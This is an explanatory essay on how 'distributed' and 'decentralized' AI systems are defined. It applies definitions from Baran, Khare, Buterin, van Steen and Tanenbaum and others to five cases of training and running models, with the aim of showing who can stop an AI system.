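# Decentralized versus Distributed AI Systems: How the Distinction Is Drawn and Why It Matters for Safety Analysis

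## What can be spread out in an AI system

An AI system is distributed when several networked machines share its work. It is decentralized when several independent parties hold authority over those machines and none of them can control the whole system. Authors define the two words differently, but it is easy to distinguish how the hardware is arranged from who controls it. A company that trains a model on thousands of its own chips has a distributed system that is not decentralized, because the company controls all of the chips.

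The difference between spreading out machines and spreading out their ownership matters for safety because overseers have so far relied on both being concentrated. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that large training clusters are an attractive target for governance because they are easy to detect and few parties control them. A developer can spread out the machines without spreading out their ownership, or the reverse. The first makes the machines harder to detect, and the second increases the number of people an official would have to deal with.

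### Training a model on many machines

A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. To train a language model, a program feeds it a passage of text and compares its prediction of each next token (a word fragment) with the token that actually follows. The program then computes what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to another passage.

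Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers use many. In data parallelism, each machine starts with an identical copy of the model and receives a different share of the training data, which it uses to compute an update to the model's weights. The machines then exchange and average their updates and apply the result, so that all the copies are identical again before the next round. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an account of two linked data centers, notes that one slow part leaves all the other chips idle.

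Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, a report on a training run over the internet, write the merging step out. Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵣ the weights that participant r has reached after training alone for a while. The participant's update is Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. Leaving aside the compression of the messages, the new shared weights are

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

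where R is the number of participants and α a step size. Take a single weight that starts at 0.50, and three participants who end the round at 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. Their updates are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.06, so with α = 1 all three continue from 0.44. In the Covenant run each participant took 30 steps alone between merges. Merging this rarely, known as low-communication training, is what makes slow links between distant machines tolerable.

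The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers also split up the model itself. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives successive blocks of layers to different chips, which pass intermediate results forward and error signals back. A machine can therefore help train a model without ever holding more than part of it. Large training runs, such as that of Llama 3 405B, combine these methods. Avraham et al. note that this run used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

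### Running the model, and what an agent is

To run a trained model, an operator loads its weights onto one machine, or several if the model is large, and the model processes users' text without changing the weights. An operator with many users loads many copies. The copies don't need to exchange anything with one another, so running a model is easier to spread out than training it.

Some kinds of training involve running the model a lot. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *TensorHub* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with the training chips in one data center and the chips running the model in another. Without any special arrangement, each chip running the model waited 7.8 seconds for updated weights in a 68-second training step. The wait fell sharply when one machine fetched the weights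 from the other data center and nearby machines copied them locally.

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as web search or running code (Google, *Gemini 2.5*, 2025), the program carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent can also start other agents and give them parts of the task. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes over 2,000 agents that spent two weeks rewriting the software of Prime Agent, the AI firm Prime Intellect's own coding agent. A recording of the sessions shows 16,758 messages between agents. All the agents worked under one parent agent, and together they used more than 200 billion tokens from a model that the firm itself serves. Shutting down that service would have stopped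 every agent, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many parties control a system.

### Five properties that come apart

The location of the machines is the most visible thing that can be spread out. Microsoft's two sites are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft gives land and electric power as the reasons for building so far apart. A dedicated fiber network lets the sites work on a single training job, and the distance between them did not give anyone else a say in that job.

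Ownership of the machines is a separate matter. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers on chips that it owned, according to *Gemini* (2023). A smaller company may rent chips instead. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a training design for companies that rent chips in several regions to train a private model. The company renting the chips directs the work, but the owner can still shut them off.

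A person or program also has to coordinate the system by admitting machines, handing out work, and merging the results. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralization here. In algorithmic centralization, the copies of the model synchronize through a single server. In operational centralization, an organization directs and monitors each chip. A network without the central server can still have an organization directing its chips, which is easy to miss in a diagram that shows only the flow of data.

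Who holds the weights determines who can run the model after training. Every participant has a full copy under plain data parallelism, but may have only a fragment under pipeline parallelism. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) takes this further, with a scheme for jointly training and running a model without ever assembling its weights in one place.

The last thing that can be spread out is the power to stop the system. Stopping a training run requires control over the merging step or over enough of the machines. A party with that control can easily lack the power to stop people from using the finished model, because that requires reaching every copy.

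### Five test cases

The table sets out five arrangements that differ on these properties.

| Case | Owners of the machines | Coordinator | Holders of the full weights | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. One company trains across three data centers | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| B. Hospitals train a shared model through one server | Each hospital | The server's operator | Every hospital and the server | Training: the server's operator. Use: each hospital, for its own copy |
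| C. Volunteers' machines train under one firm's coordination | The volunteers | The firm | The firm; volunteers may have only a slice | Training: the firm |
| D. Peers train together with no coordinator | The peers | Nobody | Usually every peer | Each peer, for its own machine only |
| E. Separate owners run copies of an open-weight model | Each owner | None needed | Every owner | Each owner, for its own copy |

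The largest firms commonly spread training across many machines while controlling it centrally. Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* explains that a single program could see the whole system and coordinated every chip, and that engineers could use it to find a machine that was corrupting data and remove it from the job within minutes.

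Case B is federated learning, in which data holders keep their data and share only updates or weights. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) divides such a network into training nodes and an aggregation server, which coordinates the process and merges the nodes' results. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German university hospitals in this way to analyze 8,104 images from heart scans. Privacy law restricted pooling the scans, so the model was sent to each hospital and a central server averaged the weights the hospitals returned.

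The coordinator in case B can be one of the participants. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a system with two clients, where the server was inside one client's network. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the other client left its weights in a shared cloud folder for the server to collect. Two institutions owned the machines and the data, but only one ran the merging step. The other could still have withdrawn and kept its data and its latest copy of the model.

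The best example of case C is Pluralis-8B, a training run reported by Avraham and colleagues. The company Pluralis Research trained a model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days in May and June 2026 with the help of 330 contributors' nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards on home-grade connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The paper's title describes the run as permissionless, meaning that anyone can join without an authority's approval. Any owner of suitable hardware could apply, but a program called the Authorizer checked each applicant's hardware and software, assigned it a place in the pipeline and issued it a short-lived credential. The firm could remove a node by declining to renew its credential, but it could not log into a volunteer's computer.

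The Authorizer was not Pluralis's only means of control over the run. The model's layers were divided into seven stages, and volunteers could join only the middle five. The first stage, where text enters the model, and the last, where predictions come out, ran on Pluralis's machines throughout, and only the company's machines averaged the weights. If Pluralis had switched its machines off, the volunteers would have had only the middle stages of the model. According to the paper, the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and operation without central orchestration is a goal.

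It also claims that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which is harder to reconcile with the set-up it describes. No volunteer's node held more than one stage, but Pluralis ran the first and last stages and kept four of its own nodes in each middle stage, so its machines together held every part of the model.

The Covenant run falls between C and D. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips could join without approval, and a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) helped to coordinate the participants. But Lidin and colleagues describe a validator program that scored the updates in each round and selected which ones would count, and whoever controls such a validator has much of a coordinator's power.

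Case D has no server and no validator with a privileged position. The usual technique is gossip learning, in which each node trains on its own data and then averages its weights with those of its neighbors in the network. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) gives the averaging step as

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ stands for the weights of node j and Wᵢⱼ for the share that node i gives them in its average. No node sees the whole network, and the nodes need no common clock. Repeated local averaging does the work of the server, since a change that begins at one node reaches the neighbors in one round and the neighbors' neighbors in the next.

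*Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) tested the method with six nodes on images of tissue. The nodes sent 12 copies of the model per round when arranged in a ring, and 30 when every node was linked to every other. The experiment did not test what happens when a node or link fails, which is a large omission if the point of gossip is to do without a center. The method alone does not make a system decentralized, because one laboratory can own all six nodes and turn them off together. Case D requires independent owners as well as peer-to-peer messages.

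Designs for larger models exist. *Go With The Flow* (2025) lets volunteers' machines determine among themselves how to route a pipeline's work, and it was tested on models of up to 7 billion weights. In mid-2025, however, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training protocol, and Pluralis's own description of its 2026 run suggests that the last step to full decentralization is hard. At large scale, case D is best treated as a limiting case that several groups are trying to reach.

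Case E covers what happens to a model after training. Covenant's developers released their model's weights under an Apache license, and the German hospital group released its own, so anyone can download, run and alter either model. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026), for example, covers both further training and running one of Google's open-weight models on cloud machines. The copies need no connection to one another, and the original developer cannot recall them. But Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing weights does not spread a capability everywhere, because running a powerful model at scale takes specialized chips that mostly sit in data centers and cost more than most people can pay. A government may therefore be able to control the hardware even if it cannot control the copies.

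### The same machines with opposite answers

Suppose 3,000 machines in three data centers, a thousand in each, are all training one model. In case A, one company controls them. An engineer there can stop the run from a keyboard, and a court or regulator that wants it stopped needs to deal with only that company.

In case D, the same machines belong to 3,000 tenants who train by gossip. The racks and cables would look the same to an inspector, but each tenant can withdraw only one machine. A well-built peer-to-peer network reorganizes around the gap and brings in replacements, which get what they need from their peers, so no single participant can stop the run, whereas in case A it is easy to say who can. To end the run in case D, someone would have to persuade or compel tenants to withdraw until too few remained to continue.

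The operators of the three buildings could cut the power in either case, because the machines are on their premises, regardless of who directs them. If D's peers moved their machines into their own homes, the operators could no longer do this.

Resilience does not explain the contrast, because case A is resilient too. When a group of chips failed during the Gemini 2.5 training run, the system continued at about 97 percent of its normal speed while the group recovered. Google's engineers built in that tolerance to handle accidents, and it did not weaken their control over the system. A network in case D may be no better than Google's at surviving the loss of a building, yet still be far harder to stop deliberately.

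Even a successful halt to training would leave the model's weights behind. In case A, the company keeps them and can delete them or restrict access to them. In case D, each peer still has a working copy of the model from the last merge and can keep running it as a separate owner, which is case E.

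## How computer scientists have defined the two words

The oldest definition still in common use is based only on hardware, so it does not distinguish a company's three-site training run from a run by 3,000 independent tenants in the same buildings. Later authors based their definitions on information, trust, ownership or the designer's reasons, and several kept the old words but changed their meaning.

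### Baran's stars and meshes

Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. In a star network, each station has a single link to a central node, so destroying that node cuts off communication between all the stations. In a mesh, stations link to several neighbors and there is no hub. Real networks mixed the two patterns, commonly as a set of stars whose hubs formed a larger star, with an extra link closing a loop. Baran wrote that people sometimes called this kind of network "decentralized" because it did not always rely completely on a single point, and he reserved "distributed" for the mesh.

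Baran used both words to describe patterns of links, and a "distributed" network was less like a star than a "decentralized" one. He thought the decentralized network, a set of connected stars, offered little protection because an enemy could still destroy communications by hitting a small number of nodes.

Baran compared network patterns by their survivability, which he defined as the percentage of stations that both survive an attack and stay connected to the largest group of survivors. Suppose an attack on 100 stations destroys 30, and 55 of the remaining 70 can still reach one another while 15 are cut off in smaller groups. Survivability is then 55 percent, because Baran counted the smaller groups as useless. If an enemy destroys only the hub of a 100-station star, survivability drops to 1 percent.

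He also defined a measure of how densely a network is linked, called the redundancy level. It is the number of links divided by the smallest number that could connect all the stations. The six gossip-learning nodes in the tissue-image experiment had 6 links in a ring and 15 when fully linked. Connecting six nodes takes at least 5 links, so their redundancy levels were 1.2 and 3.

Baran simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 array of 324 stations, raising each station's probability of destruction from zero to one. If that probability is one half, only about half the stations will survive, however good the links are. The simulation measured the extra loss from survivors that could no longer reach one another. At a redundancy level of about three, this extra loss was negligible even under very heavy attack. Baran put the requirement at three or four times the minimum number of links, or roughly 970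 to 1,290 for 324 stations, and found that adding more helped little. The networks also had sharp break-points, holding up as the attack grew heavier and then failing rapidly once it reached a certain level.

With all stations intact, links that were down about half the time did little harm. But for these results, Baran assumed that a message could take any surviving path. When he gave each pair of stations only three preset paths, even slightly unreliable nodes or links caused a marked loss. A mesh needs stations that can find new routes, and he proposed unmanned switches that would do this without a central control point.

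Baran's definition gets no closer than this to the question of control. A mesh of 324 stations is equally survivable whether one military command owns them all or 324 commands own one each. In the simulation, the enemy also attacks the stations separately, so some attacks succeed and others fail. An owner of all 324 stations could order them to shut down, and extra links would not prevent it. Baran's measure is still good for judging whether an AI system would survive fires, cut cables and crashed chips, but it doesn't show who could stop the system on purpose.

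### Khare's valid disagreements

Khare (2002), in *Decentralized Software Architecture*, based the definition on information instead of links. Suppose several computers each hold a value for the same variable, such as a price. The variable is centralized if only one location can change it and all the others must agree with that location at the same moment. It is distributed if every location computes it by the same rule, such as taking the mean, from inputs that each have one controller. It is decentralized if different parties can hold different values at the same time, all of them valid.

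Khare took examples from the stock markets of the day. On the New York Stock Exchange, every order for a share eventually reached one specialist, who set the price. On NASDAQ, a small number of dealer firms arrived at a common price through a shared computer system. Penny stocks traded "over the counter" had no single price, so two identical trades at the same moment could clear at different prices.

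Khare argues that either delay or independent agency can make a variable decentralized. If a message takes up to *d* seconds to arrive, a value must stay fixed for longer than *d*, or it will be out of date before distant machines can agree on it. A centralized variable therefore cannot change more than 1/*d* times a second. With a delay of 30 milliseconds between Los Angeles and New York, the limit is about 33 changes a second. When *N* parties share control, Khare calculates that a change can take up to *N* × *d*, so three parties on the same network could make only about 11 changes a second. Faster computers and more bandwidth do not raise these limits. When a variable changes faster than they allow, each site has to work from its own estimate of its value.

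An agency, in Khare's sense, is the set of components that act for one human authority. Its boundary separates components that accept everything the agency asserts from those that can disagree. A virus scanner that Khare's department had put on its mail server deleted several drafts of the paper. With a decentralized scanner, the sender, the recipient and the administrator could each have decided whether a message was infected.

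Whether a system is called decentralized also depends on who is describing it. To a buyer, an online auction is a decentralized marketplace, because anyone can list goods for sale. To a seller, it is a centralized auctioneer that alone determines the order and validity of bids. To an engineer, it is a distributed database running on many servers. These descriptions match how people talk, but a regulator who wanted to know whether the auction was decentralized would get three different answers. Specifying the variable in question, such as the list of goods or the validity of a bid, resolves the ambiguity.

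One weakness of the definition is that delay alone can make a system count as decentralized. A firm with two distant data centers may have to let them work from different values of the same variable, even though it can overrule either one at any time. Khare conceded that coordination among several agencies is arguably closer to the political and economic sense of "decentralized" than the effects of delay are.

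Training by averaging fits Khare's "distributed" category almost exactly, since each machine controls its own update and the shared weights come from averaging. In low-communication training, the copies of the model diverge for many steps, but the developers treat them as temporary because the next merge replaces them. Gossip learning has no step that makes all the copies identical at once, and each peer's version is as valid as any other.

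Under the agency rule, Khare placed a bank's customer inside the bank's agency for the length of a transaction, because the transaction can't go ahead unless the customer accepts the bank's figure for the balance. By the same reasoning, a volunteer's computer that has to accept a firm's merged weights is, regardless of who paid for the hardware, part of the firm's agency during the training run.

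Khare also excluded systems that are merely independent. Restaurants with separate owners can charge what they like for coffee, so they never had a central price. The word "decentralized" applies only when the restaurants belong to a franchise whose local managers may depart from a chain-wide price.

### Several authorities, none trusted by all

Research on privacy produced the definition that separates cases A and D most cleanly. In *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy*, Troncoso, Isaakidis and colleagues (2017) reviewed designs from 2000 to 2016 and complained that the field had no common definition. They define a distributed system as one with several components that coordinate by passing messages, and a single authority may manage all of them. A decentralized system is a distributed system in which several authorities control different components and none is fully trusted by all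 the others. They give the cloud data centers of Google, Facebook and Microsoft as examples of systems that are massively distributed but not decentralized.

These definitions center on authority for historical reasons. The Church of Scientology got an anonymous e-mail service shut down, and an engineer responded by designing a storage system that censors could not reach. The file-sharing service Napster kept a central index, which made it an easy target for legal demands, and BitTorrent did without one. Bitcoin came after the US Department of Justice had shut down e-Gold, a centralized online currency. In each case the designers wanted to remove the one party that someone could force to stop, which can be a benefit or a danger depending on what the system does.

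The definition also matters for security. An authority that sets up and manages every component can trust its own machines and guard against outsiders. In a decentralized system, any component may be hostile, and nobody can install a trusted component that enforces a policy on the rest. No single party in a decentralized AI system can therefore install a monitor and rely on every node to obey it.

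Troncoso and colleagues distinguish a system's network topology, the routes that messages take, from its authority topology, the power relations among its nodes. The two often match but can differ. In Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, for example, volunteers run most of the relays, but a closed group of servers called Directory Authorities maintains the list of relays. A map of Tor's traffic would not show how much the network depends on that group.

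The definition does not make clear what "fully trusted" means. The hospitals in case B keep their scans from the server, so they do not trust it with their data, but they all rely on it to average the weights honestly. Read literally, the definition makes case B decentralized, because any reservation rules out full trust. If only the averaging step matters, case B is not decentralized, because all the hospitals trust one party to do it.

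Dricot and Pereira (2018), in *SoK*, a paper on electronic voting, raise a different objection, that a system which meets the definition at one time may not meet it later. Its authorities may merge, collude in secret or leave, until one party can make decisions that everyone else has to accept. Their example is XMPP, a chat network in which separately run servers exchanged messages. Google's chat service became its most prominent member, then withdrew in 2013. People on other servers then had to open Google accounts to keep chatting with friends who used Google.

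Dricot and Pereira therefore propose a further property, soft uncentralisability, meaning that users can withdraw their trust from any authority at any time without affecting the system. Open-source code has this property because anyone who disagrees with the maintainers can copy the code and continue developing it. Open-weight models also have it with respect to use and further training. Pluralis-8B lacked it during its training run because the volunteers could not have continued without the company.

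However, their vocabulary can confuse readers. They note that "federated" has become a name for Baran's middle pattern, and they use "distributed" for a network where each node is independent, which means authority is dispersed as widely as possible. Yet they also approvingly quote Troncoso and colleagues, who use "distributed" without implying anything about authority.

### Buterin's three axes and a reply from an investor

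Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, tried to clarify the meaning of "decentralized" in a 2017 essay republished by the Foundation for Economic Education. In arguments over blockchain design, each side was calling the other's proposal centralized. Buterin called the usual three-part diagram in Baran's style "completely unhelpful" and reported that the top answer on a popular Ethereum forum used a very similar diagram with the labels "decentralized" and "distributed" swapped.

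Buterin proposed three separate axes:

- Architectural: how many physical computers make up the system, and how many can fail at once without bringing it down?
- Political: how many people or organizations ultimately control those computers?
- Logical: does the system behave like a single object or like a swarm? As a rough test, cut it in half, users included, and see whether both halves go on working as independent units.

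In this scheme, blockchains are decentralized architecturally and politically but centralized logically, because all the computers maintain one agreed record. BitTorrent is decentralized in all three ways. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites on servers around the world, resemble BitTorrent, except that one company controls each network.

The architectural axis is close to what many engineers mean by "distributed". The logical axis is useful for training because it separates systems by whether both halves can keep working after a split. If the hospital network in case B splits in half, the half without the server can no longer merge its updates. In a gossip network, both halves would continue, and their models would gradually diverge.

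Case C shows a flaw in Buterin's political question, which is who controls the computers. The volunteers in the Pluralis run control their own computers, but the firm decides who may join, runs the merging step, and could end the run. An analyst who counted only computer owners would find hundreds of parties and miss the firm.

A large number of owners also does not show that they will fail or resist independently, as Buterin himself points out. If all the nodes run the same software, one bug affects them all. If 70 percent of a blockchain's miners are in one country, that country's government can seize their machines. A hardware maker might also give in to pressure to build in a remote off switch. The Covenant training run had a similar dependence, since its independent participants all needed the same model of Nvidia chip.

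Yahya (2018), in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, replied that "decentralization" should refer only to the political axis. Yahya argued that engineers can already describe the architecture as "redundant" and "fault tolerant", and that "unified" describes a blockchain's data better than "centralized". In Yahya's view, decentralization should mean the degree to which power over a network is spread across many independent people whose interests represent those of everyone in the network.

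Yahya wrote the essay for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrencies and other digital assets. The firm has an interest in the essay's larger claim that blockchain networks matter because they offer new ways of decentralizing power. The essay's point about vocabulary is good and does not depend on that claim. A regulator learns more from being told that a system can keep working after losing any two machines than from being told that it is architecturally decentralized.

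The reply is most useful for its list of four kinds of power. Gatekeepers decide who may take part, enforcers run the code that applies the rules, architects can change the rules, and profiteers gain from them. Yahya warns that a network may look decentralized but still depend on a master list of approved participants. The Authorizer controlled admission to the Pluralis run in this way, which counting the graphics cards would not have revealed.

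The requirement that power-holders be representative is harder to defend. Under it, a network run by 10,000 independent operators counts as centralized if the operators' interests conflict with those of its users. Such a conflict may be a good reason to distrust the network, but an official who wants to stop it still has to deal with 10,000 operators, and calling the network centralized obscures this.

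### Machines that have to be apart

In the fourth edition of *Distributed Systems*, a standard textbook, van Steen and Tanenbaum (2023) distinguish decentralized from distributed systems by the reason their processes and resources are on several computers. In a distributed system, these are "sufficiently" spread, meaning that the designers have used as many machines as they need for speed and reliability. In a decentralized system, they are "necessarily" spread, because something prevents the designers from bringing them together. Van Steen and Tanenbaum also reprint the three familiar diagrams, but call them "really not that meaningful".

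Google Mail is their example of a distributed system. A user's mail program appears to connect to two servers, but many computers operate under those two names and together handle about 10,000 messages a second. They call federated learning decentralized because an organization's rules keep its data inside the organization, so the training has to happen there. They call a blockchain decentralized because its participants do not trust one another enough to use a simpler system. They also count systems that monitor something remote, such as a power plant or a satellite, as decentralized because the sensors have to be located there.

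Van Steen and Tanenbaum aim partly to discourage students from decentralizing for its own sake. Designers often reject a central solution because it has a single point of failure. Van Steen and Tanenbaum answer that a single point is easier to manage and that engineers can harden it against faults and attacks. They add that a design can be centralized in its logic but not in its hardware. The internet's domain name system, for instance, has one root, but 13 root servers implement it, each a large cluster of computers.

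However, the definition is a poor guide to who controls a system. A railway that monitors its own tracks has to put sensors beside them, so the definition counts its monitoring system as decentralized even though one company controls every part. The same could be true of Microsoft's linked data centers in case A. If no single site could have supplied enough land or power, the data centers had to be spread out, and the definition would count a training run controlled by one company as decentralized.

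Lo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture*, classify federated learning the opposite way. They distinguish where data and computation are located from who holds authority, and they list federated learning among distributed systems whose authority may still be central. The classifications differ because van Steen and Tanenbaum consider why the data stay where they are, while Lo and colleagues consider who manages the system. Anyone who wants to know who could halt the training needs to know who manages the system.

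### Must a decentralized system be distributed?

Troncoso and colleagues define every decentralized system as a distributed one. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) object in *Defining Decentralization* that this doesn't fit some systems commonly regarded as decentralized, since a cryptocurrency's nodes may sit in one data center or even on one host computer. Similarly, if a hundred people each own one machine in the same hall and none of them commands the others, the system seems decentralized but not distributed.

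The counterexample of a hundred networked machines in a hall works only if "distributed" means spread over a distance. Troncoso and colleagues require components to pass messages and say only that they are usually located apart, so the hall meets their definition. Later in their paper, Szeląg and colleagues count separate hosts in one data center as several locations, so the hall is distributed by their standard too.

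Their formal definition helps to settle the matter. It starts from one function of the system, such as holding data or merging updates, and takes two counts:

- λ is the number of nodes at which the function takes place.
- μ is the number of separate centers that those nodes fall under, judged by a stated criterion such as ownership or authority.

A function is distributed if it is spread across more than one node (λ > 1), and it is decentralized by a given criterion if those nodes fall under more than one center (μ > 1). Szeląg and colleagues apply this to a federated-learning network with one server and four clients. The data and local training are each spread across four nodes under four centers, so λ and μ are both 4. Merging takes place at one node, so both are 1. The researchers call the system as a whole partially decentralized. If three servers did the merging, λ would be 3, and μ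 would be 3 if a different authority controlled each server or 1 if a single authority controlled them all.

If every node has exactly one owner, there cannot be more owners than nodes, so μ ≤ λ. Any system with μ > 1 must then also have λ > 1, so decentralization implies distribution, even in the framework used to question that implication.

The implication fails only when several parties hold authority over the same node. The framework permits this if the analyst justifies it. Lo and colleagues describe a real arrangement in which several institutions jointly decide how to share time on one mainframe. Buterin draws a similar comparison with a parliament, where the members all meet in one chamber but the people who maintain the building gain no substantial power over the votes. Joint control of a single machine is rare among the AI systems in cases A to E, all of which use many machines.

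In the hall of a hundred machines, the value of μ depends on the criterion. By ownership, μ is 100. By control of the electricity supply, it is 1, because only the building's operator controls the supply. Szeląg and colleagues argue that a claim of decentralization is incomplete until someone states the function and the criterion. They compare "decentralized" to "healthy", because with both words the listener must infer from context which of many respects the speaker means.

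They acknowledge that their method has limits. The analyst has to specify the centers, and a network diagram will not reveal a hidden common owner. If the analyst declares no shared center, the method treats each node as its own center, although a lack of evidence for common control does not prove independence. The method also counts every center as one, whether it runs a single node or nearly all of them, so capturing such imbalances requires measures of concentration.

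The paper also scores how well a system stays connected when nodes are removed, but one of these scores gives a strange result. Void Tolerance runs from 0 to 1 and falls if removing a node that performs a function would cut off other parts of the network. In the five-node star, the function of holding data scores a perfect 1 because removing a client isolates no other node. Removing the server would disconnect every client, but the server holds no data, so the calculation excludes it. The design with one server and the design with three both average about 0.67 across the three functions. Baran's older measure does reflect the star's dependence on its hub, since survivability falls to one station in five when the hub is lost. Szeląg and colleagues describe their scores as purpose-built and replaceable, and the distinction between λ and μ does not depend on them.

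### Verdicts on the five cases

Van Steen and Tanenbaum, Lo and colleagues, and Szeląg and colleagues classify federated learning themselves. The other classifications in the table come from applying each definition to cases that its authors did not discuss.

| Definition | A. One company, three sites | B. Hospitals and one server | C. Volunteers under one firm | D. Peers with no coordinator | E. Separate copies of an open-weight model |
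|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baran: links | Decentralized, if each site has a hub | Centralized | Mixed: a mesh between fixed ends | Distributed, if well linked | No network |
| Khare: valid values | Distributed | Distributed | Distributed | Decentralized | Independent |
| Troncoso and colleagues: authority and trust | Distributed only | Depends on which kind of trust counts | Distributed only, if all must trust the firm | Decentralized | Neither |
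| Buterin: political axis | Centralized | Decentralized | Decentralized | Decentralized | Decentralized |
| Yahya: power | Centralized | Mostly centralized | Mostly centralized | Decentralized, if the peers are many and representative | No network |
| Van Steen and Tanenbaum: necessity | Distributed, unless one site was impossible | Decentralized | Distributed, if the firm could have rented chips | Decentralized | Neither |
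| Lo and colleagues: authority | Distributed | Distributed, with central authority | Distributed, with central authority | Decentralized | No common task |
| Szeląg and colleagues: function and criterion | Distributed, centralized in authority | Partially decentralized | Partially decentralized | Fully decentralized | Decentralized in ownership |

All the definitions give case D the same name except Baran's, which calls it "distributed" because the mesh was the end of his scale. Baran also differs from the others on case A. Its three company data centers, each with a local hub and a link to the other two, look much like his picture of a decentralized network.

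The main disputes are over B and C, where many parties own machines and one party merges the results. A policymaker who learns from the textbook that federated learning is decentralized could easily conclude that nobody can stop it, when the server's operator can. "Partially decentralized" is a safer description, but it is also of little use without the explanation that the hospitals own the data and the operator controls the merge.

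Case E, in which people run their own copies of a model, fits the definitions worst. Most of the definitions apply only to networks whose parts exchange messages or share a task, and these people do neither. Khare's word "independent" describes them best.

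## How AI researchers and policy writers use the two words

AI researchers have distinguished "distributed" from "decentralized" at least twice. The distinction concerned the goals of software agents in 1990 and who coordinates a training run in 2025. Many AI policy writers use the words without either distinction in mind, so the same phrase can refer to a single company's data centers or to a network of volunteers.

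### Shared goals and separate goals

Demazeau and Müller separate two fields of research in *Decentralized A.I.* (2016), a reissue of their 1990 collection of workshop papers. Distributed AI is about how a group of entities can solve a global problem together, while decentralized AI is about an autonomous agent that shares a world with other agents. They define an agent as anything intelligent that acts rationally and intentionally, given its goals and current knowledge. An agent may work on its own tasks or cooperate with others. Its knowledge of the other agents is imperfect, but it can update that knowledge by observing the world or exchanging messages.

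This distinction depends on goals, not on machines. A researcher who simulates a hundred rival traders on one laptop is doing decentralized AI, even though shutting down the laptop would stop all of them. The 3,000 tenants in case D own their machines and answer to no one, but their network is closer to distributed AI because they are training one model together, which is a global problem.

Goals matter for safety even when it is clear who has control. If two companies' agents negotiate a price on one cloud provider's machines, the provider can switch off both, but one agent can still deceive the other while they run. Conversely, agents with a shared goal may have nobody directing them. In a 1991 workshop paper, Kraus and Rosenschein imagine robots working together on Mars that lose radio contact and must each work out alone where the others will go to meet.

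The 1990 terminology soon began to blur. The statement of purpose in Steiner and Müller (1991), *Pre-Proceedings of the 3rd European Workshop on Modeling Autonomous Agents*, notes that agents in classical distributed AI had mainly pursued a common goal, but that the field had recently begun to allow agents with unrelated goals. "Distributed AI" was therefore coming to include what Demazeau, who co-chaired the workshop, had called "decentralized AI" a year earlier. The organizers called the whole subject "multi-agent systems", which is still its usual name.

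### With or without a coordinator

"Distributed training" used to mean training a model on several chips. Kryś and colleagues consider that meaning obsolete because every leading language model now needs many chips, so the term no longer separates one large training run from another. In July 2025 they proposed new definitions:

- Distributed training takes place across "multiple physically distant pools of compute, with a central entity coordinating the process".
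- Decentralised training uses computing power and other contributions from a community, "without a central coordinating entity".

Some writers who use "distributed training" to mean training across several data centres also call it "multi-data centre training" or "geographically distributed training". Either would be a better choice, because computer scientists still use "distributed" for machines in the same room.

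Kryś and colleagues want separate terms because the two kinds of training use the same algorithms but have different motives and raise different problems for governments. Companies spread training over several sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one. The largest runs at the time drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 were for 5 gigawatts or more. Community projects hope to open up AI development and offer a counterweight to the largest technology companies. In slides for a conference talk, Kryś and colleagues describe the community projects' motives as mainly "ideological".

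They also sort training runs by the number of parties contributing and the number of locations. Their chart has four cells:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One contributing party | Centralised: Grok 3 | Distributed: GPT-4.5 |
| Many contributing parties | ? | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

Grok 3 is from Elon Musk's company xAI, and GPT-4.5 is from OpenAI. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, using chips on several continents connected over the internet.

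The chart does not match the definitions, because its axes count parties and places, whereas the definitions depend on whether there is a coordinator. INTELLECT-1 is in the decentralised cell because many parties contributed from many places. Yet Kryś and colleagues write that no training protocol had become fully decentralised. Their slides list INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralised training but mark the lack of a central coordinating entity as still "to be achieved".

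If INTELLECT-1 had a coordinator, the run listed as decentralised on the chart also fits the definition of distributed training, which requires distant pools of compute and a central coordinator but does not specify who owns the pools. The definition of decentralised training can be read charitably as a goal, and the examples as attempts to reach it. That was reasonable in 2025, but a policymaker who looked up INTELLECT-1 on the chart and then read the definition would wrongly conclude that the run had no coordinator.

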